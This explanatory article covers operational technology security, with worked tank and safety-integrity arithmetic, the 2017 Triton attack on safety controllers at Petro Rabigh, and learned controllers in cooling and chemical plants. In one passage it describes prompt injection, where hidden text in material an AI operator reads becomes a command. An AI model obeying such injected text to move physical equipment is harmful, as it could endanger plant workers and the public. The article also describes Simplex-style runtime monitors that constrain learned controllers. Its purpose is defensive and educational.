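# Control systems for plants, buildings and fire protection, and how AI changes their risk

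## What operational technology is and why its failures are physical

Operational technology (OT) is programmable equipment that monitors physical processes or directly changes them. It opens valves in a waterworks, holds the temperature in an office block, unlocks the exits when a fire alarm sounds and checks whose badge may open the server room. The term distinguishes it from information technology (IT), the computers that store and move data such as e-mail and payrolls. Engineers also use the term cyber-physical systems for systems in which computation and a physical process affect each other through sensors and actuators. Because OT controls physical equipment, a fault in it, or an intruder who reaches its controls, can cause a flood or keep an exit locked.

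Owners have begun to add AI to this equipment, and attackers have begun to use AI to target it. The effect on risk in each case depends a good deal on how the equipment already works and what protects it.

### The definition and its edges

US agencies use a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the third revision of NIST's handbook, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that "interact with the physical environment" or manage other devices that do. These systems "detect or cause a direct change" by monitoring or controlling devices, processes and events.

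In that definition, "programmable" excludes purely mechanical devices, such as the float valve in a toilet cistern, while "detect or cause" includes equipment that only monitors. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports high temperature in a server room and a person in a control centre who then switches on an extra air conditioner. This arrangement counts as OT even though the sensor and the air conditioner are connected only through a person.

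The handbook's examples of OT are industrial control systems, which run a plant or utility; building automation systems, which run heating, ventilation, cooling, lighting and similar services; transportation systems; physical access control systems; and systems that monitor or measure the physical environment. Building automation systems are also called building management systems, the name used from here on. An older list, from SP 800-37 Rev. 2 and still in NIST's glossary entry *operational technology*, includes building management systems, fire control systems and physical access control mechanisms alongside industrial control systems. The newer list no longer names fire control separately but still covers it, since Stouffer and colleagues count fire among the things a building management system controls. The draft fourth revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*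 (2026) keeps the definition and expands the coverage of buildings and water systems. Public comment closed on November 30, 2026.

Buildings deserve attention because people tend to picture OT as refineries and power stations. US federal civilian agencies alone occupy more than 8,000 owned or leased buildings (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*), and all of them contain some mix of ventilation, power, water and door controls.

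### One control loop

Almost all OT works as a loop. In a tank where water should stay at a steady level, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, which is the target level, and computes a correction. It sends the correction as a command to an actuator, in this case a motor that turns the inlet valve. The valve changes the flow, the flow changes the level, and the sensor measures again.

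Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. In manual mode, people control the equipment entirely themselves.

The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its sensors, runs a fixed program, sets its outputs and starts over. The program may be as plain as "open the valve below this level, close it above". A common refinement is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which works from the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and reading:

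correction = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

An engineer chooses the three constants so that the level settles quickly without swinging back and forth. According to Stouffer and colleagues, loops in OT repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, with the output of one becoming the setpoint of the next.

The operator screen, which engineers call the human-machine interface, sits above the loop. It displays the state of the process and lets operators change setpoints, alarm limits and the control program's parameters. Its information about the tank comes from the sensor, and an operator in a control room has no other view of the water.

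A supervisory network joins the sites of a utility that has many of them. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is software that gathers data from distant controllers and sends them commands. In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints when needed. The PLC at the far end runs the local loop by itself, so if the link to a pumping station breaks, the control centre will usually lose its view of the station before the station loses its water.

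A building management system works the same way. Sensors report temperature and humidity to a controller, which signals a box in the ductwork to let through more or less air. Door readers and fire detectors send signals to their own controllers. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state when it passes set limits.

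### A tank with a false reading

Numbers make it easier to see how a loop fails. Let the tank have a floor area of 10 square metres. Water enters at 0.6 cubic metres a minute and leaves at 0.4, so the tank gains 0.2 cubic metres a minute, and the level rises by

(0.6 − 0.4) ÷ 10 = 0.02 metres, or 2 cm, a minute.

If the water is 50 cm below the rim and keeps rising at the same rate, the tank overflows in 25 minutes. Normally the control system prevents this. If the setpoint is 10 cm above the present level, the water reaches it after 5 minutes. The sensor detects this, the PLC throttles the inlet to 0.4 cubic metres a minute, and the level stops rising 40 cm below the rim.

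If the sensor now sticks at its present value, the reading stays 10 cm below the setpoint, and the PLC keeps the inlet open, exactly as its program specifies. The real level passes the setpoint at minute 5 and reaches the rim at minute 25, after 5 cubic metres of water have filled the headroom. Water then spills over the edge at 200 litres a minute.

A high-level alarm does not help either. If an engineer set it to 20 cm below the rim, it should sound at minute 15, but it relies on the same stuck reading, which never reaches the limit. The operator's screen shows a steady level, as it does in normal operation. A control centre that polls every 60 seconds receives 25 readings before the overflow, all identical and all but the earliest badly wrong.

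What goes wrong depends on the value at which the sensor sticks. If it sticks above the setpoint, the PLC shuts the inlet, the level falls by 4 cm a minute, and eventually any pump that draws from the tank runs dry. If it sticks exactly on the setpoint, the PLC leaves the valve where it is, and any difference between inflow and outflow accumulates unnoticed. PID control can make matters worse, because a constant error makes the summed term grow without limit and the controller keeps opening the inlet further. An inflow of 0.8 cubic metres a minute from the start would fill the headroom in twelve and a half minutes.

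Several things could still keep water off the floor. Flow meters on the two pipes would show 0.6 cubic metres a minute going in and 0.4 coming out. Over ten minutes, that adds 2 cubic metres of water and should raise the level by 20 cm, which contradicts a level reading that has not changed. A separate float switch near the rim, with its own wire to the inlet valve, would cut the flow whatever the sensor reading. A person walking past could also see the problem and stop the flow. These safeguards work because they do not rely on the stuck reading.

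A false level reading has the same effect on the water whether the sensor wore out or somebody tampered with it, but tampering can be harder to detect. A worn-out level sensor doesn't affect the flow meters, so their readings can still show that something is wrong. An intruder may falsify those readings too, so that they agree with the false level. Stouffer and colleagues list false information to operators among the main kinds of OT incident, and say intruders send it to hide changes they have made or to get operators to take a harmful action themselves. Their list also includes unauthorised changes to commands or alarm limits, interference with safety systems, and blocked or delayed data, which can cause loss of view (operators cannot tell what the process is doing) or loss of control (they cannot change it).

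### How OT security differs from office IT

Much ordinary security advice works badly for the tank. Office IT puts a high value on secrecy, but nobody gains much from learning the water level, while a false level or a dead controller does real harm. OT defenders therefore usually rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three. Stouffer and colleagues write, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, a login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is sensible on an office laptop but hazardous on a console that an operator needs during an emergency.

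OT also has stricter availability requirements than IT. An IT department can reboot a malfunctioning server, but many industrial processes run continuously, and an unplanned stop may spoil the product or strain the equipment. The handbook recommends that OT degrade in steps, from full automation to partial automation to manual operation. But in a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

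Control systems must respond on time, but the limits vary widely. A delay of several seconds does no harm in the tank. Some electrical protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds end to end under the IEC 61850 standard, as cited in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Security software that adds a few milliseconds of checking would go unnoticed in an office, but in an electrical protection system it could make a protective device act too late.

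OT also stays in service much longer than IT. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that typical IT components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four federal departments and bureaus, describes a lifecycle of decades. Even on the lower estimate, a controller from 2011 is only now reaching the end of ordinary service, and its designers could at best have planned for the threats known in 2011.

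Old equipment is a bigger problem because owners can't update it freely. Patching a PLC commonly means stopping the process it runs, and owners must plan such outages days or weeks ahead. The vendor and the user both need to test the patch beforehand, because a bug in it could do as much damage as an intruder. Some OT runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches, and an owner who installs third-party security software without the vendor's approval may lose the vendor's support. CISA warns that even searching for weaknesses with active scans or routine penetration tests can disable some older systems. These systems also often keep few logs, which can make it hard to establish what happened in an incident.

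Many industrial network protocols don't check who sent a message. If the tank's PLC uses one of these, it will accept a new setpoint from any machine on its network, just as it would from the control centre. CISA published guidance on the problem in February 2026, subtitled "Why Johnny Can't Authenticate". MeriTalk reports that the agency noted that secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades.

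CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food about why owners don't use secure protocols, and their reasons, as reported by Help Net Security, seem fairly reasonable. Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did. Operators feared that the extra computation would break timing limits. They also worried that if a digital certificate, which proves a device's identity, expired, the network might drop a critical safety message. But many mistakenly thought secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would hide the traffic from their own monitoring tools. Signing a message proves who sent it and that nobody altered it, while leaving the content readable. For the tank, signing matters more than encryption. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, expects the industry to be working around insecure protocols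 for decades (*CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026).

For a long time the missing checks did little harm, because OT networks were isolated and an intruder had to get into the building first. These networks have become less isolated as owners adopt standard computers and network equipment, connect plants that still run older equipment to corporate systems, and give vendors remote access for maintenance. NIST warned in August 2026 that the risk to building systems rises significantly as owners connect them to corporate networks and the cloud.

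Finally, some of the damage is permanent. CISA's zero-trust guide says that the effects of an IT incident, by contrast, are often limited to data or services, though people also come to depend physically on IT services. Restoring a PLC's program from a backup does not undo the flooding of a cellar or heal a crushed hand. Many OT incidents cause only lost production, but defenders cannot plan on that. It also makes little sense to rate an OT intrusion by the number of records or machines it touched, since one compromised controller may be enough to cause permanent harm.

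### Four ways in which AI enters

The official handbook's guidance has not kept up with AI. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning, among other technologies, but NIST's summary of the main updates in the draft released in September did not mention either. In practice, AI is used in four roles around a control loop, and the tank example illustrates how much they differ.

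A learned controller is an AI control program that gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation instead of from hand-written rules. It might move the inlet valve itself, or choose the setpoint that an ordinary PLC then holds. It could save energy by filling the tank when power is cheap. But it still depends on the level sensor, as the PLC did, and engineers have no short list of rules for predicting how it will respond to a reading unlike any in its training.

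**AI as monitor.** An anomaly detector learns or models a plant's normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the plant departs from it. Comparing the flow meters with the stuck level reading is a hand-built version of this. SecurityWeek's summary of government guidance lists detecting anomalies at PLCs and finding early signs of equipment trouble in SCADA data as uses. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, places machine learning typically in layers 0 to 3 of the Purdue Model, a standard ranking of plant equipment from the sensors and actuators at the bottom to the business network at the top. A monitor cannot open a valve, but it can miss an attack or raise so many false alarms that operators stop responding.

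**AI as assistant or operator.** A language model can work at the operator screen, where it reads measurements, logs and manuals, and answers questions or recommends a step. With the stuck sensor, it might well assure the operator that the level is steady. If the owner also lets it send commands, the model becomes an operator itself, and an attacker can get in by hiding text in the material it reads that it then follows as an instruction. This technique is known as prompt injection. The government guidance recommends error-checking to keep an AI agent's outputs within expected bounds. For the tank, that could be a fixed rule that refuses any setpoint within 20 cm of the rim, regardless of its source.

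**AI as the attacker's tool.** The plant itself may contain no AI. In November 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that wants tougher standards and more funding for OT security, reported on earlier CISA warnings that attackers use AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers. According to The IT Nerd's account of that report, the scripts exploit familiar weaknesses such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach from the internet. *AI Attacks on OT*, a December 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, relays CISA's view that attack frameworks built on AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If so, AI creates no new kind of danger for the tank. But speed alone is a problem for an owner who needs weeks to schedule a patch. The post argues that such an owner does better to take the controller off the internet,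 which can be done before the next planned outage.

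## The 2017 attack on safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant

In 2017 intruders reprogrammed safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They used malware that researchers call Triton or Trisis. It was the first publicly known malware built to target a safety instrumented system, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the American industrial security company Dragos. Nobody was hurt. The plant shut itself down twice, and the second shutdown led investigators to the intruders.

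The case is a useful baseline because AI played no part in it. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (2019), by Miller, Brubaker and colleagues at FireEye, describes tools that people built and deployed, and the recognisably human habits they showed in doing so. Petro Rabigh had hired FireEye, a security company, to investigate.

Petro Rabigh began as a joint venture between the oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. It covers about 3,000 acres and makes more than 5 million tons of petrochemicals a year, according to E&E News, which reconstructed the attack in 2019 from interviews and unpublished documents. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led Aramco's investigation, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions from high pressure and temperature.

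### Layers of protection

Plants of this kind have several layers of protection against an explosion, each meant to work when the ones before it have failed. If the pressure in a vessel starts to climb, basic control, the same sort of loop that holds the level in a water tank, acts to lower it. If that fails, an alarm sounds and an operator has some minutes to act. If the pressure still climbs, the safety instrumented system cuts the feed or the heat. Finally, the pressure itself can push open a relief valve, which is held shut by a spring and needs no electricity or software.

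The safety instrumented system has sensors, a controller that processes their readings, and final elements such as shut-off valves. Most of the time it takes no action, but when its sensors detect a dangerous condition, it responds automatically, without operator input. E&E News compares it to a household circuit breaker.

The design depends on keeping the safety system separate from the control system. Lecture notes on OT security from LMU (2026) call for different hardware, software, networks and even maintenance teams for each. But Dragos reported that many owners put both systems on one network, because shared wiring is cheaper and lets operators see safety data on their ordinary screens. An intruder who reaches the control network can then also reach the safety controllers.

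Petro Rabigh used Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. Each contains three processors that run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Say that each processor, independently of the others, gave a wrong output once in 1,000 cycles, which would be terrible equipment. Two or more would then be wrong together in only about

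3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003,

or three cycles in a million.

### The arithmetic of a safety function

Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. SIL 1 covers probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, SIL 3 from 0.001 to 0.0001, and SIL 4 from 0.0001 to 0.00001.

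The probability is an average because a dormant device can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Take a shut-off valve that sticks once in 500 years on average, and that staff test once a year. A stuck valve will go unnoticed for about half a year, so the function is unavailable for roughly

(1 ÷ 500) × (1 ÷ 2) = 0.001

of the time, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Testing twice as often would halve the figure.

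To get from there to accidents, engineers multiply by how often the plant needs the function. Consider a furnace in which unburnt fuel can build up, a hazard that a relief valve does little about. If dangerous conditions arise once in 10 years and the safety function fails once in 1,000 demands, the expected accident rate is

0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. If someone disables the function, the second factor becomes 1 and the rate rises to one accident in 10 years.

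That is a thousandfold increase in risk, but the chance of a dangerous demand arising by itself over two months would still be under 2%. An attacker who wants an explosion at a particular time therefore has to cause the demand as well. The 10-year and 10,000-year figures then no longer apply, and the accident happens when the attacker chooses, unless some other layer prevents it.

US government analysts said in 2017 that degrading a safety system will not upset a plant that is working correctly, because the safety system does not run the process. But they warned that Triton's code could be "very damaging when combined with malware that impacts the process in tandem", according to a Canadian Centre for Cyber Security alert that quotes their analysis.

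### Two shutdowns

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a Triconex safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Engineers looked for a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week.

Accounts still conflict over who missed the intrusion in June. Gutmanis told a conference in 2019 that Schneider had wrongly blamed the trip on mechanical failure, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site. It said the plant removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that cutting the power had already cleared their memory. Schneider said it could check only whether the controllers performed their safety function, and they did. E&E News, however, reported that Schneider specialists ran tests at the plant. In both accounts, the engineers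 were looking for a broken part when there wasn't one, which gave the intruders two more months.

The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on August 4. Control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the outage lasted 10 days, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That figure looks low, because E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day. The laboratory describes a complete shutdown, while E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, but even a partial shutdown of that length should have cost more.

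Engineers searched more widely in August and found odd traffic between the office network and the plant's operational workstations. Petro Rabigh called in Aramco's team, which at first could not rule out a malicious insider. The team found the Triton files, a good deal of other malware, and six infected safety controllers. The intruders had come in from the office network through a badly configured firewall.

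Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that FireEye's investigators found the controllers had shut down because the program code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) traces the anomaly to bugs in the malware. FireEye had only "moderate confidence" that the attackers tripped the plant by accident, but later evidence is consistent with an accident. The intruders tried to delete their tools once they realised that the plant had noticed them, and they fought to keep their access.

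The fail-safe design worked as intended, so the corrupted controller led to lost production. Gutmanis still said the company "got lucky", which also seems right, because the check caught a mistake in the malware. Without that mistake, the malware might well have stayed in place unnoticed.

Each controller has a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program when it is in the "run" position, but Dragos found that the plant had been operating with the switch in the "program" position. The FBI now advises owners to audit the keys and to have operator stations show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Schneider fixed the weakness in a version released in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use.

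### When failures are neither random nor independent

The calculation that gave one accident in 10,000 years multiplies the frequency of demands by the probability of failure. This is valid only if the two are independent, so that a dangerous demand is no more likely to occur while the safety function is not working than at any other time. The calculation also treats failures as random, with a rate that engineers can estimate from experience with similar equipment.

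Engineers know that failures are never fully independent, since one flood can disable two controllers and one bad batch of valves can put the same defect in several places. They allow for these common causes, but the allowances also depend on how often such events occur. An intruder disables the safety function deliberately and can, at around the same time, create the dangerous condition it is meant to handle. Records of past equipment failures don't give a probability for such an attack.

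Miller and colleagues found that the intruders at Petro Rabigh had a foothold on the distributed control system, which ran the process, before they reached the safety system. They did not use it to interfere with production, but they could have tried to push the process outside its safe limits and disable the system that should have responded. In such an attack, the operators would have been relying on screens fed by equipment that the intruders had entered.

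Other safeguards weaken in the same way. Voting among three processors protects against a stray error in one of them. If an intruder loads the same altered program into all three, they will agree with each other and be wrong. Routine tests have a similar limit, because they look for parts that have stopped working. According to US prosecutors, the conspirators designed Triton to make the system run unsafely while it appeared normal. The SIL figure may remain perfectly accurate for wear and random faults while giving no information about tampering. (Engineers face a related problem when they ask whether an AI component can earn a SIL at all, since its errors aren't random wear either.)

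Relief valves are less vulnerable to an intruder, because their springs can't be reached over a network. A valve that fails to open one time in 100 will fail about as often whether a fault or an intruder caused the excess pressure. According to Dragos, an attacker who wants to cause real damage has to find a point in the process where removing the safety function leads to destruction and no physical device intervenes. Dragos expected the ordinary layers of protection to limit the worst outcomes in most cases. I would trust that more for a pressure vessel than for a furnace.

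### Indictment and sanctions

Iran was the first suspect, partly because a group that analysts link to its government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. In October 2018 FireEye instead tied the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM), a Russian state institute in Moscow. FireEye had "high confidence" in that link but conceded, as E&E News reported, that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton.

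The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2020) sanctioned the institute on October 23, 2020. A federal grand jury indicted an institute programmer, Evgeny Gladkikh, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the charges on March 24, 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists them as conspiracy and attempt to damage an energy facility, which carry up to 20 years each, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the group researched similar U.S. refineries and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. A week after the unsealing, the Treasury added Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director to its sanctions list, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

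The charges are allegations, and the motive remains unclear. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, which led some observers to suggest that the plant was a convenient place to practise. It is also uncertain what the attackers meant to do with their access. Dragos never obtained the files that held the replacement safety logic, so its analysts could not work out what would have happened to the process.

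### How much time and skill it took

Miller and colleagues write that the intruders spent almost a year in the target's networks before reaching the workstation engineers use to program the safety system. Their post draws on two victims and does not specify which one this was. Idaho National Laboratory says only that the intruders were inside Petro Rabigh's networks by May 2017, about three months before the August shutdown. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, has said they had been there since 2014, which is hard to check. Some of the group's tools date from 2014, so even a quick intrusion would have followed several years of preparation.

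The attack required several kinds of skill. Someone had to get through an office network and into a control network unnoticed, and Miller and colleagues found a mixture of public and custom tools used for this. Probably someone else had to understand a proprietary safety controller well enough to alter it while it ran. FireEye thought that whole teams at the institute might have taken part. Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, described attackers with "unlimited resources" and plenty of time.

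Causing physical damage would have taken still more work. Dragos judged that an attacker needs only some knowledge of a plant to stop it, but damaging it takes detailed knowledge of the process and of what each safety function protects, probably more than an intruder could steal over a network. Little of this work carries over to the next target, because the malware ran on only one controller model with a narrow range of internal software versions, and every plant configures its safety system for its own hazards.

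AI help for attackers, which laboratories have begun to measure, could therefore matter a lot or a little, depending on which part of an attack it speeds up. Getting into the office network faster would have saved the Triton group some months, but its malware would still have been faulty. Help with finding the bugs would have helped the group more, because the bugs led to the attack's discovery.

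## Learned controllers running data-centre cooling and a chemical plant

The Triton group had to alter a controller's program secretly, but some owners now choose to replace part of the program with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training. By 2018 Google had AI controlling the cooling of several data centres, and in 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let an AI controller operate the valves of a distillation column for 35 days.

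These controllers read and output numbers, so prompt injection, an attack on language models, does not work on them. Most of their weaknesses involve the sensors.

### From advice to control at Google

In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that advised data-centre operators on how to cool the servers with less energy. People vetted each recommendation and carried it out. The operators learned some new practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that the advice took too much effort to follow. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which makes the changes itself while operators supervise.

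Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions that would break a safety limit, and those whose effects it can't predict with confidence. From the rest, it chooses the option predicted to use the least energy and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

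At launch, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% lower than before AI control, and nine months later it was about 30% lower. Because the comparison is with an earlier period, the savings may partly reflect other changes made in the meantime. The figures also exclude the energy used by the servers.

### How reinforcement learning picks a setpoint

Later trials in ordinary buildings used a fairer comparison. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of a controller called BCOOLER on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The plants chill water to cool the buildings' air. BCOOLER uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions earn the highest numerical reward by observing their results.

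A reinforcement-learning problem has a state, a set of actions and a reward, and real equipment also needs constraints. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read its state, which consisted of 50 measurements such as temperatures and flow rates. Its action consisted of 12 choices, including each chiller's setpoint and the number of pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. The constraints were 59 rules on the actions and 24 limits on the sensor readings that should follow.

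In symbols, the controller looks for actions that

maximise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, subject to a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max and c ≤ u.

Here r is the reward at each step, a is the action, c is a measurement such as the warmest water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and u is its upper limit. A program can guarantee the limit on a by never issuing a value outside the allowed range. The limit on c applies to future conditions, so the program has to predict c.

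Take one of the 12 actions, a chiller's setpoint, and suppose that the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). BCOOLER has ten neural networks, and it treats the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty, which it adds as a margin. With invented figures, one cycle might look like this:

| Setpoint | Predicted power plus margin | Warmest water plus margin | Result |
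|---|---|---|---|
| 42°F | 310 + 5 = 315 kW | 42.4 + 0.3 = 42.7°F | Allowed |
| 44°F | 290 + 5 = 295 kW | 44.3 + 0.4 = 44.7°F | Allowed, and chosen |
| 46°F | 275 + 10 = 285 kW | 46.1 + 0.6 = 46.7°F | Rejected |

The real program scores up to 100,000 combinations in each cycle and has to finish within a minute. In 5% of cycles it tries a promising action whose result is uncertain, because otherwise it would collect little data on anything new. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on how the plant had behaved.

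To measure the savings, the trial alternated days between BCOOLER and the plant's conventional rules for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and load. BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other, and kept within the limits about as well as the conventional rules did. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment ran close to capacity and BCOOLER had fewer choices. These figures are smaller than Google's 30% but more trustworthy.

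The trials are more than four years old, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still uses them as its main example for commercial cooling, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might instead be predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of its options and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, however, call their own algorithm similar to Google's. The label matters little for safety, because either way the program acts on predictions it learned from sensor data.

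### Two valves on a distillation column

BCOOLER chose setpoints and left ordinary control loops to reach them, but Yokogawa's controller at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, moves the valves directly. The chemical company JSR owned the plant at the time of the trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. The plant's column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. The liquid level has to stay steady while the plant uses as much waste heat as it can. Rain or snow could upset this balance, and neither PID control nor more advanced conventional methods had maintained it, so operators set two valves by hand.

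Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so Yokogawa (2022) trained the controller on a simulator that engineers had set up from the plant's design information. The engineers then checked the controller against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, operators typed its suggested valve positions into the control system, much as Google's operators had done in 2016. After these steps, the controller ran the column alone for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, and the product met the standard for shipment.

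The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and after almost a year Yokogawa (2023) announced that the controller had been formally adopted. The company reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and caused no problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff put the controller's reliability at 100%.

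A year without failures isn't enough to show that the failure rate is very low. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, T hours without one gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/T failures per hour. For 8,000 hours, that is one failure in about 2,700 hours, or roughly three a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record so far can't show it, so the plant's safety has to depend on its other safeguards.

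Yokogawa (2025) reported a later, larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated controllers of the same type were running acid gas removal, which uses an amine solution to strip hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. The company trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Initially, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. All of Yokogawa's figures come from the vendor and its customers. The stakes are higher than in an office cooling plant because hydrogen sulfide is toxic, and it is the gas that investigators feared at Petro Rabigh.

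### Safeguards and the Simplex architecture

Each of these controllers works inside older safeguards. The simplest is a fixed range for each action. BCOOLER could set a chiller only between 40 and 52°F, whatever its networks predicted. At Google, the local control system repeats the range check when an instruction arrives. Operators there can also turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

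In the building trials, the plant accepted BCOOLER's instructions only after an operator had flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Yokogawa's controllers run within the plant's existing control system, which keeps its interlocks and can work with emergency shutdown equipment.

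Operator override depends on people being willing to use it. During the 35-day run, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A faster process might not leave time for a phone call. The fallback at Yokkaichi is also partly manual, because conventional automation never managed those two valves. The longer the AI runs the column, the less practice operators will get at controlling them.

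The Simplex architecture is a standard design for pairing a capable controller that engineers can't fully check with a simple one that they can. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller does something simple, such as halting the system. A safety monitor switches control between the two.

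The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which applies Simplex to autonomous vehicles, the main difficulty is designing this switching rule, because it requires a clear line between safe and unsafe states.

For the 10-square-metre water tank, simple arithmetic can draw that line. Let a learned controller run the inlet valve, while the safe controller does nothing except close it. The inlet delivers at most 0.8 cubic metres a minute, and in the worst case nothing flows out, so the level rises by 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.08 metres, or 8 cm, a minute. If the monitor checks once a minute and the valve takes two minutes to close, the water can rise by up to

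(1 + 2) × 8 = 24 cm

after it crosses the line. A monitor that switches at 25 cm below the rim is therefore just early enough. Nobody needs to understand the learned controller to rely on this. Whatever it does, the tank won't overflow, provided that the level reading, the valve and the assumed maximum inflow are right.

Testing and verification before deployment can't guarantee that a learned system will behave only as its designers anticipated, so something has to enforce the limits while it runs. This is why *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex. In the original Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues added a way to hand control back to the neural controller, and used the takeover to retrain it.

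The arrangements for Google's system and BCOOLER resemble Simplex, but when they hand back control because the AI has broken a limit, they do so later than a Simplex monitor should. BCOOLER can also hand back control earlier, when it finds no permissible action, but that check relies partly on its own networks' predictions. These arrangements seem reasonable for chilled water, which can run a degree too warm for ten minutes without hurting anyone, but a gas plant also needs a separate safety instrumented system.

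### When the limit reads the same sensor

A safety monitor can only be as good as its readings. Let x be the true water temperature, and let the sensor read low by b, so that it shows x − b. A monitor that holds the reading to a limit u then allows

x − b ≤ u, or in other words x ≤ u + b.

The real limit has moved up by b for every safeguard that uses this sensor. Warmer water takes less energy to produce, so even a learned controller that works as intended will tend to go right up to the new limit, where the water is too warm.

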